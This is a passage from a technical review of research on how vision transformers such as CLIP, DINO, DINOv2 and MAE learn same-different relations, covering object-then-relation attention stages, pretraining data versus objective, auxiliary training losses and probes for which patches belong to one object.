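| MAE | 94.9% | 94.9% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| None (random weights) | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

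Several pairs of scores in this table match to the last decimal, which would be unusual if they came from separate sets of test images. Small differences between scores are therefore weak evidence.

The large differences are in RMTS, where accuracy drops on unseen combinations by 8.3 points for the ImageNet classifier and 9.5 for DINO. Both networks also do better on familiar combinations than they did after training on all 256, with DINO rising from 87.7% to 94.7%. CLIP shows neither the drop nor the gain. The gain would be expected if the other two networks partly learn individual objects, since 32 objects are easier to learn than 256.

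After training on the 32 combinations, the best encoder, CLIP ViT-B/32, scored 98.0% in discrimination but only 86.2% in RMTS on entirely new shapes and colours.

Lepori and colleagues measured each network's disentanglement by averaging its best interchange intervention accuracy (the percentage of edits that succeed) for colour and for shape. Networks with higher averages were more accurate on familiar combinations, unseen combinations and entirely new objects, in both tasks.

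The comparison includes only six networks for discrimination and five for RMTS, excluding one that stayed at chance. A correlation has to exceed about 0.81 with six points, or about 0.88 with five, to differ from zero at the 5% level. CLIP and DINOv2 also had far more pretraining data than the rest, so anything else that comes with more data would also tend to correlate with accuracy.

The disentanglement score also depends on accuracy. Even if an edit gives the network exactly the state it would have if the object really had the new colour, a network that misjudges 24% of such images will still give the wrong answer about 24% of the time. This lowers its score even though nothing is wrong with how it separates shape and colour. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that some source images for the edits contain combinations the network never saw in training, so they don't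 find the score's correlation with performance on unseen combinations very surprising.

They also mention earlier work on variational autoencoders, networks that compress images and reconstruct them. It found no correlation between disentanglement, which is how well a network separates an image's properties, and later performance. They don't consider this a strong counterexample, because many of those networks hadn't separated the properties to begin with. A better test would use many fine-tuning runs of one encoder, because runs with the same data and objective can differ in how well they generalise.

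### The case for data scale

Lepori and colleagues suggest that CLIP and DINOv2 develop the two stages because of the amount of pretraining data, not the objective. In their comparison, the stages become clearer as the number of images rises. But each increase in data also comes with a different objective, so either could explain the trend.

Comparing DINO with MAE or DINOv2 doesn't isolate the effect of data or of the objective. DINO and MAE have different objectives and the same amount of data, but neither shows stages, so this comparison shows only that these two objectives don't produce stages at this scale. DINOv2 has a related objective to DINO's and about 111 times as much data, but it also uses an additional objective and curated images.

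The suggestion draws on Raghu and colleagues, who did keep the objective fixed. They trained supervised vision transformers on either JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images, or ImageNet alone. ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 learned short-range attention in their early layers only with the larger dataset, but the smaller ViT-B/32 learned it with either.

The amount of data seems to matter relative to the size of the network, and for a base-size network ImageNet was enough. This weakens the argument for the main study, whose networks are all base-size. (Most of them use smaller patches than ViT-B/32, so the result may not carry over exactly.)

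Raghu and colleagues also compared networks trained on parts of JFT-300M with networks trained on all of it. With only 3% of the images, about 9 million, the early layers produced representations very similar to those learned from the full dataset. The later layers needed much more data, especially in the large model. If the encoders in the main study behave the same way, a shortage of data should affect the relational stage more than the perceptual one.

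### The case for the objective

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared two objectives on the same data by training ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with each. In contrastive learning, the network learns to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of an image and different outputs for different images. The other objective was masked image modelling, the approach behind MAE. The contrastive network attended over much longer distances than the masked one, especially in its later layers. DINO behaved like the contrastive network, and MAE like the masked one.

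Park and colleagues also found that, in the later layers of contrastive networks, almost all tokens attend to the same places. They measured this with normalised mutual information,

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $q$ is the token that attends, $k$ is the token it attends to, $I$ is how much knowing one says about the other, and $H$ is the uncertainty about each separately. A low value means that attention hardly depends on which token is attending. In the contrastive network, it was much lower in the later layers than in the masked one.

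This could explain why DINO shows no stages. Imagine a head that gives every token the same pattern, with 45% of attention on the star, 45% on the cross and 10% on the background. Tokens in both objects then attend equally to the star and the cross, so the head mixes within-object and between-object attention, much as Lepori and colleagues describe for DINO. MAE would lack stages for the opposite reason, because its later layers mostly attend to nearby tokens. If so, DINO and MAE fail to develop stages in different ways despite having the same amount of data, which an explanation based on data alone would miss.

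This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Park and colleagues studied networks that had not been fine-tuned on the same-different task, and that fine-tuning could change their attention. Second, CLIP is also trained with a contrastive objective, and its later layers also have patterns that repeat across tokens, yet its stages are clear. The comparison in CLIP seems to happen before those layers, so an account of DINO would have to explain why the same doesn't happen in DINO.

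The difference in attention between the objectives is well supported. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) derives mathematically that masked reconstruction leads to diverse attention patterns, while contrastive learning collapses to global ones. Walmer and colleagues compared six released versions of ViT-B/16 and found that attention became more local in the early-to-middle layers of all six. It then grew longer-range again in the supervised network, CLIP, DINO and another contrastive network, but stayed shorter in MAE and BEiT, which learn by reconstruction.

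DINO's attention shifts from local to global with depth by Walmer and colleagues' measure, but DINO has no stages by Lepori and colleagues' measure. The shift is therefore not enough to produce an object stage followed by a relational one. Difficulty finding objects probably doesn't explain the lack of stages either, because in all six networks that Walmer and colleagues tested, the overlap between attention and the main objects in photographs had levelled off by the early-to-middle layers.

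Work on shape recognition also suggests that the pretraining objective matters. For *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images by arranging the same 16 square pieces in two ways, so that one image shows, for example, a wolf and the other an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so it can't rely on the pieces alone. There are nine categories, so guessing gets both right about 1% of the time.

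Among 86 networks, the best were DINOv2 and models trained with text, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. A supervised ViT-B/16 scored 23.6%, while a SigLIP model with the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy scored 77.8%. Doshi and colleagues attribute the top models' performance to their training objectives, whereas Lepori and colleagues attribute a similar split between encoders to data scale. The most successful networks in both studies tend to have unusually large training sets, so neither comparison separates the effect of the objective from that of data scale.

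### Changing the stages without changing the data

More recent experiments have changed the order of local and global attention while keeping the data fixed. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained an eight-layer network on small datasets (50,000 to 100,000 images) with and without several common training techniques, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangular piece of one image into another. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the early layers developed very local attention in every version trained with CutMix and in none trained without it. The researchers think that having to classify images from partial regions encourages the network to use local information.

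The most local head's average attention distance fell from 0.316 to 0.008, where 1 is the diagonal of the image. On the 8 by 8 grid, the nearest neighbouring patch is $1/(7\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.10$ away, so an average of 0.008 means that tokens give at least 92% of their attention to themselves. This suggests that the head moves hardly any information. Attention this local would still count as very strong within-object attention in Lepori and colleagues' measure. The experiment shows that local attention doesn't require millions of images, but it doesn't show that the network builds representations of objects.

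*Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) compares networks grown during training with an ordinary network that had 24 layers from the start. The grown networks started with four layers and repeatedly gained copies of existing layers until they had 24. All were trained on ImageNet for the same number of steps. In DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, the ordinary network's attention was most local around layer 11 of 24. In the grown networks, the local phase came at layers 3 to 6, and the shift to global attention also came earlier.

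This is particularly relevant to the argument from scale because the DINOv3 networks were ViT-L/16, the size at which Raghu and colleagues found no early local attention after supervised training on ImageNet alone. The grown networks developed it fairly early from the same images with a different training method, so a large dataset is not the only way to get early local attention.

Growing MAE instead made its attention cycle every four layers, starting global and becoming most local in the third layer of each group. The cycle persisted through much longer training. In the 24-layer version, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 60.3% to 63.6%, so a network can improve while moving away from a single shift from local to global attention. For DINOv3, moving the local phase changed this accuracy by only about 0.3 points. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues didn't test how these changes would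 affect same-different judgements.

To test the effects of scale and objective directly, one could train the same network with several objectives, each on several amounts of data, and then repeat Lepori and colleagues' measurements. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *Data or Language Supervision*. They trained CLIP and DINO from scratch using the same ViT-B/16 architecture and the same 10 million images, for 20 epochs each. The two models reached similar linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO), but CLIP responded more to the kind of object and to text in the image, while DINO responded more to colour and style.

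Liu and colleagues didn't measure object-level attention or test same-different judgements, but their code is public, so others could fine-tune such networks and check for stages. If only CLIP developed them, the objective would have to be part of the explanation. If neither did, the result would be harder to interpret, because the networks were trained on only 10 million images. The ImageNet classifier had more, and its stages were already only loosely separated. In that case, a concurrent study that Liu and colleagues cite would be a better place to look, because it scaled both objectives to billions of images.

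Scale can also be measured by image presentations, which count an image each time it is shown in training. Liu and colleagues put DINO's original training at 384 million presentations. CLIP's training had 33 times as many, but it used more than 300 times as many distinct images. A proper test would have to vary the number of distinct images and the length of training separately.

### Are the stages necessary or sufficient?

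MAE scores 98.0% in discrimination and 93.4% in RMTS without clear stages, so a network can do well on familiar objects without them. The stages could still matter for new objects, where memorisation doesn't help. CLIP, which does have stages, is the only encoder to succeed on the photorealistic scenes, but one case isn't enough to show that the stages are the reason.

Convolutional networks provide stronger evidence that the attention pattern isn't necessary. CLIP's ResNet-50 doesn't have attention heads in every layer, yet it generalised better than CLIP's ViT-B/16 in some of Tartaglini and colleagues' experiments. After fine-tuning on handwritten characters, the ResNet averaged 88.9% on the other kinds of object, compared with 82.0% for the ViT. The ViT was better after fine-tuning on squiggles.

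Much smaller convolutional networks can also learn the relation. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* used ten same-different tasks, each with a different kind of shape. Ordinary training minimises the total loss of one set of weights $\phi$ on all tasks, $\sum_t L_t(\phi)$. Meta-learning instead looks for starting weights $\theta$ that do well after a step of practice on each task:

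$$\sum_t L_t(\phi_t), \qquad \phi_t = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_t(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. In each episode, the network trained on four to ten labelled images and then classified three new ones. With the same images, a six-layer network was close to chance on most tasks after ordinary training but almost perfect after meta-learning. When meta-training left out one kind of shape, the network still scored about 95% or more on that shape in seven of the ten cases, but it did worse on arrows, straight lines and scrambled shapes.

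This network could still process objects before relations in some other way. Its convolutional layers build in some progression from local to global processing. Depth also mattered, since a two-layer network stayed at chance on most tasks even with meta-learning. The experiment shows that attention stages are not required, but nobody has checked whether the six-layer network represents whole objects before comparing them.

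A loose progression of this kind seems to be common in vision models. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) compared four large models, including DINOv2, a supervised ViT and a convolutional network, by checking which images had the most similar representations at each layer. Layers at similar relative depths generally matched best, and the models grouped images by features such as colour and texture before grouping them by meaning. However, the supervised models lost much of the information about colour and texture in their late layers, while DINOv2 kept it. Since this broad order also appears in a supervised ViT, it can't explain why only some encoders have clear object and relational stages.

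DINOv2 is the main evidence that stages are not sufficient, since it shows them on the photorealistic scenes but scores only 48.0%. The ImageNet classifier is further evidence, since it has loose stages but a lower RMTS score than MAE. DINOv2's problem is unlikely to be a general inability to combine parts into shapes, because it recognises both images in 61.1% of the visual anagrams. Whatever its attention pattern, a network also has to extract the right properties and compare them in a way that generalises to new images.

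These comparisons are all between different networks. Disrupting the stages within one network would be a more direct test, and a method from Doshi and colleagues would suit it. They restricted attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time, letting each patch token attend either only to patches within one or two steps on the grid or only to patches farther away. Blocking long-range attention in the middle layers sharply reduced performance on the anagrams, while blocking short-range attention had little or no effect. A follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), also found that the middle layers were essential, and that the best networks kept precise information about position into deeper layers.

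The long-range result fits well with a relational stage in the middle of the network, but the short-range result raises a question about the perceptual stage. In Lepori and colleagues' images, no two patches of an object are more than two steps apart, so blocking attention within two steps would remove all within-object attention. The anagrams consist of much larger pieces and may depend less on nearby patches, and other layers could have compensated for the blocked one. Blocking short-range attention in several early layers of the fine-tuned CLIP at once would show whether it needs within-object attention to make its judgements.

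## Training networks to follow the two stages

Encoders with and without clear stages also differ in their pretraining, so comparing them can't show whether the stages themselves improve performance. To test this more directly, Lepori and colleagues trained vision transformers from random weights and added loss terms that push them towards staged processing. The architecture and images stay the same, so a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the added terms, though it is harder to tell which of their effects on the network causes it.

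The training images contained only 32 of the 256 shape-colour combinations, and networks trained on them from scratch did poorly without help.

### The disentanglement loss

The disentanglement loss acts on the object tokens at layer 3. One probe has to predict the object's shape from half of a token's 768 numbers, and another has to predict its colour from the other half. The probes learn alongside the network, and their errors also change the network's own weights. In essence, the loss is

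$$L_{\text{dis}} = -\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i \in O}\left[\log p\left(s_i \mid \mathbf{h}_i^{(1)}\right) + \log p\left(c_i \mid \mathbf{h}_i^{(2)}\right)\right]$$

where $O$ is the set of object tokens, $s_i$ and $c_i$ are the shape and colour of the object that token $i$ belongs to, and $\mathbf{h}_i^{(1)}$ and $\mathbf{h}_i^{(2)}$ are the two halves of the token's state.

This loss doesn't fully enforce disentanglement, because it rewards each half for containing its own property but doesn't penalise either half for containing the other's. The limited training images even make some mixing useful. Each shape comes in two colours, so each colour comes in two shapes on average. A shape probe given only the colour would be right about half the time, compared with one time in 16 for a random guess.

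### The pipeline loss

The pipeline loss acts on attention and builds on the head scores that the researchers had used to measure CLIP. It rewards within-object attention in layers 3, 4 and 5, and between-object attention in layers 6 and 7, roughly following CLIP's own order. For RMTS, it also rewards between-pair attention in layers 8 and 9. In each of these layers, the loss applies to a random subset of 4, 6 or 8 of the 12 heads, which the researchers chose before training and then kept fixed. It can be written as

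$$L_{\text{pipe}} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|}\sum_{\ell \in \Lambda}\left(1 - \frac{1}{|H_\ell|}\sum_{h \in H_\ell} a_{\ell h}\right)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the set of rewarded layers, $H_\ell$ is the subset of heads in layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell h}$ is head $h$'s score, from 0 to 1, for the kind of attention that the loss rewards in that layer.

Suppose the chosen heads in a discrimination network average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for within-object attention in layers 3 to 5, and 0.5 and 0.6 for between-object attention in layers 6 and 7 (invented numbers). The loss is then (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.3.

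The constraint is fairly loose. It doesn't apply to layers 0 to 2 or to the remaining heads in the rewarded layers, so a network could score well while some heads still compare objects early on. The loss also doesn't specify how a head distributes its attention within an object.

### Accuracy with the added losses

| Task | Added loss | Training images | Test images | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
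| Discrimination | None | 77.3% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| Discrimination | Disentanglement | 97.3% | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Discrimination | Pipeline | 95.6% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| RMTS | None | 49.2% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| RMTS | Disentanglement | 53.9% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| RMTS | Pipeline | 66.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| RMTS | Both | 95.1% | 94.1% | 77.4% |

In discrimination, either loss alone raises test accuracy by more than 17 points. In RMTS, neither helps much alone, but together they raise accuracy from chance to 94.1%. Lepori and colleagues conclude that a network can fail at either stage. Repairing one stage is enough for a simple relation but not for a more complex one.

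The baseline networks do as badly on their training images as on the test images. On this dataset, they therefore hardly learn the task at all, rather than memorising the examples and failing to generalise. The added losses mainly make the task learnable.

These losses help less with generalisation, especially in RMTS, where accuracy falls by almost 17 points on unseen combinations. CLIP showed no such drop after fine-tuning on the same 32 combinations. In discrimination, the disentanglement loss surprisingly leaves a larger gap (8.5 points) than the pipeline loss (1.6 points), although separate codes for shape and colour are supposed to help with new combinations. The mixing that the training images allow could explain this.

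The main table gives a test accuracy of 94.1% for the full RMTS combination, but the appendix gives 91.4%. The appendix figure is probably a typo, because two digits are swapped and both tables give 77.4% for unseen combinations. The main table also lists a gain of 44 points over the baseline's 50.1%, which fits 94.1%. For the disentanglement loss alone, one table gives 54.4% and the other 49.4%. Neither figure changes the conclusion, but differences of a few points between these networks don't mean much.

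### Which terms matter

The pipeline loss has separate terms for within-object and between-object attention, so the researchers also trained networks with only one of them. In discrimination, networks reach 88.8% on test images with the within-object term alone, 91.1% with the between-object term alone, and 93.9% with both. Either term alone therefore gives most of the benefit.

For RMTS, they tried all 16 combinations of the disentanglement loss and the three attention terms. These are the most informative ones, with the appendix's figure for the full set:

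| Terms included | Test images | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 91.4% | 77.4% |
| All except within-object | 87.7% | 76.5% |
| All except between-pair | 83.2% | 68.8% |
| All except between-object | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| All except disentanglement | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Disentanglement and between-object only | 85.6% | 68.7% |
| Within-object and between-object only | 61.3% | 50.8% |

The disentanglement loss and the between-object term are both essential. Each of the four networks trained with both reached at least 83.2%. Of the twelve that lacked at least one, eleven scored 51% or less, and the twelfth reached 61.3% but was near chance on unseen combinations. Lepori and colleagues report no error bars, and any single run could have been unlucky, but random variation is very unlikely to produce such a clean split.

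Removing the between-pair term lowers accuracy on unseen combinations by about eight points, whether or not the within-object term is present. The within-object term makes the least difference. Adding it to the other three raises test accuracy by 3.7 points, but adding it to just the disentanglement loss and the between-object term lowers it by 2.4 points. Accuracy on unseen combinations changes by no more than a point in either case.

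### Must within-object attention come first?

Removing the within-object term doesn't remove the perceptual stage, because the disentanglement loss still requires the result of that stage, which is tokens that represent shape and colour by layer 3. These results therefore don't clearly count against the idea that a network has to attend within objects before it can compare them.

It may even bring within-object attention back indirectly. In ViT-B/16, a single patch may not show enough of an object to identify its shape, so the easiest way to satisfy the shape probe is for each token to collect information from the object's other three tokens in layers 0 to 3. The within-object term would then be largely redundant. Measuring attention in the network trained without that term would show whether this happened.

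The term is also a poor proxy for building objects out of patches, since tokens can satisfy it by attending to themselves. Any benefit could instead come from preventing heads from bringing in irrelevant information too early.

In ViT-B/32, an object fits into one patch, so a token can represent its shape without attending to any other patch. Without added losses, this network got 87.7% of the RMTS training images right but only 51.4% of the test images, which suggests memorisation. With the disentanglement loss, training accuracy fell to 70.2% and test accuracy was 50.2%. Encouraging good object representations therefore did not help without also encouraging the comparison.

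The ablations therefore support the claim that a network trained from scratch on RMTS does much better when shape and colour are available in an early layer and attention between the objects comes after that. They don't show that within-object attention must come first, because how the network gets the shape and colour seems to be less important.

A loss that favours attention within objects can help in other settings. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) added a branch to selected attention layers of a vision transformer, with a loss that restricts attention to patches of the same object class. This improved classification, including on unusual and deliberately corrupted images, and made the network rely more on shape than on texture. But a loss defined by class groups the patches of two dogs in one picture together, so it wouldn't separate attention within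 an object from attention between two objects of the same class.

### Help with learning or with computing?

The between-object term may be essential because it directs attention to the partner object. In ViT-B/16, a token has to attend to the four tokens of its partner among 196 patches, and until some head does this, training provides little useful signal about how to compare the two objects.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied this kind of difficulty in a task where the right attention pattern is known exactly. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to output 16 more. Each output bit depended on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits was odd or even, and the network had to learn which three. Its loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly each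 time some heads began attending to the right input bits for another output bit. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

The network trained on RMTS without added losses got only 49.2% of its training images right, which looks much like one of these flat periods. If so, the pipeline loss works by supplying an attention pattern that is hard to find by chance. But attention isn't the only obstacle in RMTS, because the full pipeline loss fails there without the disentanglement loss.

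This explanation makes the results less informative about what a trained network needs. A pattern can greatly help a network learn a task without being the only way to do it, and the network might learn another solution with more data, longer training or a different starting point. Baherwani and colleagues also tested language models of several sizes, each trained from ten random starting points. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while others of the same size did. A simple test for the vision transformers would be to turn off the pipeline loss once accuracy is high, continue training, and see whether the stages remain.

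### Extra information and missing controls

The added losses give the network much more information than an order of processing. The pipeline loss requires knowing which patches belong to which object and which objects form a pair. The disentanglement loss uses the shape and colour of every object. With 32 equally common combinations, that is 5 bits per object, or up to 20 bits for an RMTS image, whereas the "same" or "different" label provides only one. Some of the improvement could come from this richer supervision. A control for the disentanglement loss would be to train the probes on the full 768 numbers instead of on separate halves, which would provide the same labels without requiring separation.

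Lepori and colleagues also did not control for the order of the stages. They tried neither a reversed schedule, with between-object attention in layers 3 to 5 and within-object attention afterwards, nor a shuffled one. All their successful RMTS networks had the disentanglement loss at layer 3 and the between-object term at layers 6 and 7, so the experiments show that this order works, but not that it works better than another.

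*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) shows how useful such controls can be in ordinary image classification. The researchers gave a new network only the attention maps of a pretrained one, and the new network learned everything else from scratch. With a 24-layer MAE as the teacher, copying the maps raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 85.1%. Training the new network to imitate the maps gave 85.7%, the same as fine-tuning all of the teacher's weights. Copying maps from a teacher with random weights reduced accuracy to 72.7%, so the benefit depended on the particular pattern and not just on having one imposed.

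Li and colleagues also copied the maps of only some layers. Later layers were generally more useful than early ones, and the last 15 layers gave almost the full benefit. They infer that a vision transformer can learn good low-level features by itself if it is given the way to combine them, but can't learn how to combine them by itself if it is given the features. This agrees quite well with the RMTS ablations, where the network needed the between-object term but not the within-object one. The comparison is loose, though, because those late layers cover more than half of the network and their maps don't separate objects from relations.

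### From imposed stages back to CLIP

Even with better controls, successfully training a network from scratch would show only that a network *can* solve these tasks in stages. CLIP starts fine-tuning with features and attention patterns learned from 400 million images, so its learning problem is different and it could be using attention differently.

The effect of an attention pattern also depends on the rest of the network. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the transfer experiments with 20 teachers from 11 families. Transfer helped with seven families, but with the other four, new networks scored up to 5.1 points lower on ImageNet than networks trained without transfer. CLIP and DINOv2, the two encoders with the clearest stages in the same-different tasks, were both among those four. With a small DINOv2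 as the teacher, transferring only the early layers didn't help either.

Qin and colleagues traced the failures to small differences in architecture, not to poor attention maps. The standard vision transformer lacks parts such as CLIP's extra normalisation step and DINOv2's learned scaling factors. When they added the missing parts to the new network, with random initial values, transfer helped for all four families. The parts did not help by themselves, since adding CLIP's to a network trained without transfer lowered its accuracy from 69.0% to 66.7%.

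## Same-object signals in encoders without task fine-tuning

The evidence for two stages comes mostly from networks fine-tuned to compare small, flat shapes. A perceptual stage must distinguish each object's patches from those of other objects. If CLIP's original training produced such a stage, the released encoder should already carry information about which patches belong together, including in ordinary photographs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 looked for this information in encoders with their pretrained weights frozen. They found it in CLIP, but at very different depths, and their results for MAE conflict.

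### A probe for pairs of patches

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues trained probes to predict from two tokens whether their patches belong to one object, a property they call IsSameObject. They used ADE20K, a set of photographs that comes with outlines of the objects. Their most accurate probe is quadratic, meaning that it multiplies the two tokens together:

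$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(\mathbf{x}^\top W_1^\top W_2\, \mathbf{y} + b\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are the tokens, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices that project each token to a shorter vector, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The two matrices differ only in the signs of some rows, so the order of the patches does not affect the probability.

A linear probe is poorly suited to telling whether two patches match, because it gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. Suppose car patches score 3 and boat patches score 1 (invented numbers). Two car patches add up to 6, two boat patches to 2 and a mixed pair to 4. No threshold puts 6 and 2 on one side and 4 on the other. Multiplication solves this easily. If car patches have the value 1 and boat patches −1, the product is 1 for both kinds of matching pair and −1 for a mixed pair.

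In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe was the most accurate from the middle layers onwards. It also beat a probe that first assigns each patch to an object and then compares the assignments.

| Encoder | Depth of peak (0 to 1) | Baseline errors removed | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 38% | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 14% | 76.3% |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 42% | 84.2% |
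| DINOv2-Large | 0.78 | 64% | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | 0.77 | 59% | 88.8% |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.82 | 54% | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 51% | 86.7% |

The baseline, always answering "different", is 72.6% accurate because most pairs of patches come from different objects. CLIP's probe removes a little more than half as many of the baseline's errors as DINOv2-Large's probe does. A simpler method, which applies one threshold to the distance between the two embeddings, reaches 77.2%, slightly more than MAE's trained probe.

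Li, Salehi and colleagues suggest that captions help CLIP group an object's patches by giving the object a label, such as "the red car". They didn't test this, and here too the encoders differ in training data as well as objective.

The comparison with DINOv2 may also be unfair to the other encoders. DINOv2 processed each image whole, as a grid of 1,369 patches. CLIP takes smaller images, so the researchers cut each photograph into crops of 256 patches and ran the encoder on each crop. They treated MAE and the supervised network in a similar way. The encoders had the same baseline, which suggests that the patch pairs came from the whole photograph. If so, more than 80% of a patch's possible partners were outside its crop, where it could not attend to them.

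CLIP's peak at 0.65 corresponds to layer 15 of 24, or roughly layer 7 in a 12-layer network. This is well past layer 3, where within-object attention peaks in the fine-tuned CLIP. But CLIP's accuracy varied little across layers, so the exact position of its peak is not very informative. In DINOv2-Large, by contrast, the signal clearly emerged in the middle layers and peaked later.

### Whether DINOv2 uses the signal

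Attention scores are also products of two projected tokens, so a head could use a same-object signal directly. Li, Salehi and colleagues compared the probe's scores at one layer of DINOv2-Large with the attention weights at the next, using an image of two identical cars and a boat. In the middle layers the correlations were 0.163 and 0.201, so a linear relationship accounts for only 3 to 4% of the variation in attention. The researchers expected a modest correlation because attention has many other functions. Some of the correlation could come from distance, since nearby patches tend to share an object and to attend to each other.

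They then disturbed the signal at layer 18. The probe's matrix picks out a component of each token, which they treated as the token's grouping information. Shuffling this component among an image's patches made objects harder to recover from the tokens, even with a newly trained readout. The average overlap between predicted and true individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the DINO training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each patch's component with the average over its true object raised the overlap to 37.0%.

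These results suggest that the component matters to DINOv2, but it might contain more than grouping information. If it also encodes what a patch looks like, shuffling it would do damage even if DINOv2 did not use the grouping information. Shuffling another component of equal size would help distinguish the two explanations. The ablations cover only DINOv2, so they give no evidence about how CLIP uses its signal.

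### Identical objects in the late layers

Telling two identical objects apart is a harder test, and it is especially relevant because every "same" image in the discrimination task contains two matching objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it separated individual objects, and in the late layers it increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

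In the simpler image with two identical cars, the scores for pairs of patches from different cars were close to 0 before layer 12, but many were close to 1 by the last layer. Identical patches differ only in their position, so the network must use position to tell them apart. Positions became much harder to read from the tokens at layer 21, which fits the rise in scores.

This may not harm a network that compares objects. Such a network has to keep two matching stars separate while it collects each one's properties, but afterwards their growing similarity could indicate that they match. No one has tested whether any network uses the late merging this way.

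### How grouping falls off with distance

Patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well by grouping neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often a probe correctly groups two patches of the same object when they are $d$ patches apart. The results fit an exponential decay towards a floor:

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

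The length scale $\lambda$ sets how fast grouping weakens with distance, $a$ is the size of the distance-dependent part, and $c$ is the floor. For CLIP ViT-L on COCO, another set of photographs with outlined objects, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 patches and $c$ about 0.42, so the distance-dependent part halves about every 5.3 patches. Singal is cautious about the exact length scale because it changes with the probe and with how the distances are binned.

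Singal also reports the AUC, the chance that a same-object pair scores higher than a different-object pair (guessing gives 0.5). CLIP's was 0.85 but MAE's was 0.54, so MAE had hardly any signal whose decay could be measured.

In CLIP ViT-L, 7.6 patches span about 106 pixels. Objects in the same-different images measure about 28 pixels, so each fits well within that distance, but two different objects often do too. A signal that only groups neighbouring patches would not reliably separate them.

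Singal acknowledges that some decay is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The floor means that the probe still groups some distant patches, which Singal argues reflects object class. In DINOv2, the probe wrongly grouped patches from two objects of the same class 13.5 percentage points more often than patches from objects of different classes. The gap was 12.5 points in DINOv3, and it remained after matching for distance. Simple similarity between tokens gave gaps of only 4.8 and 6.0 points.

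The link between the floor and class is tentative. The floor comes from pairs within one object, while the class gap comes from pairs of different objects. Singal connects them because they rise and fall roughly together across four layers in each of the two DINO models. There is less evidence for CLIP, whose decay and floor come from one layer and one probe.

### Matching pairs for distance and category

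In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which neither distance nor category helps to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. Every pair of patches comes from objects of one category in the same image, such as two zebras. Each pair within one zebra is matched with a pair across the two zebras that has the same horizontal and vertical offset. This matching lowered the AUC of proximity alone from 0.79 to 0.5 on same-category COCO pairs.

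The test matters because easier ones can reward the wrong ability. When Sabri and colleagues reconstructed the ADE20K test that Li, Salehi and colleagues had used, only 1.0% of the pairs came from two objects of the same category. With pairs of this kind on another dataset, knowing whether two patches share a category was enough for an AUC of 0.948. (The July 2026 paper *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) partly avoids this problem by scoring the quadratic probe only on patches of the same category, though without matching their offsets.)

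Sabri and colleagues tested eight base-size encoders and trained no probe. They compared patches by their tokens in the residual stream, by the queries, keys and values inside each head, and by the attention between them. For each measure, they chose the best layer or head on 102 images, then tested it on 1,414 images from COCO. These are the AUCs for five of the encoders:

| Encoder | Residual stream | Values | Query-key scores | Attention |
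|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.728 | 0.746 |
| SigLIP | 0.562 | 0.584 | 0.693 | 0.702 |
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.690 | 0.738 |
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.742 | 0.765 |
| Supervised | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.609 | 0.625 |

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what information it passes on. In all eight encoders, the best measure based on queries and keys separated individuals better than the values did. At the same heads, the values were better at separating categories. Such a head can therefore distinguish two zebras when it attends, while passing on the information that both are zebras.

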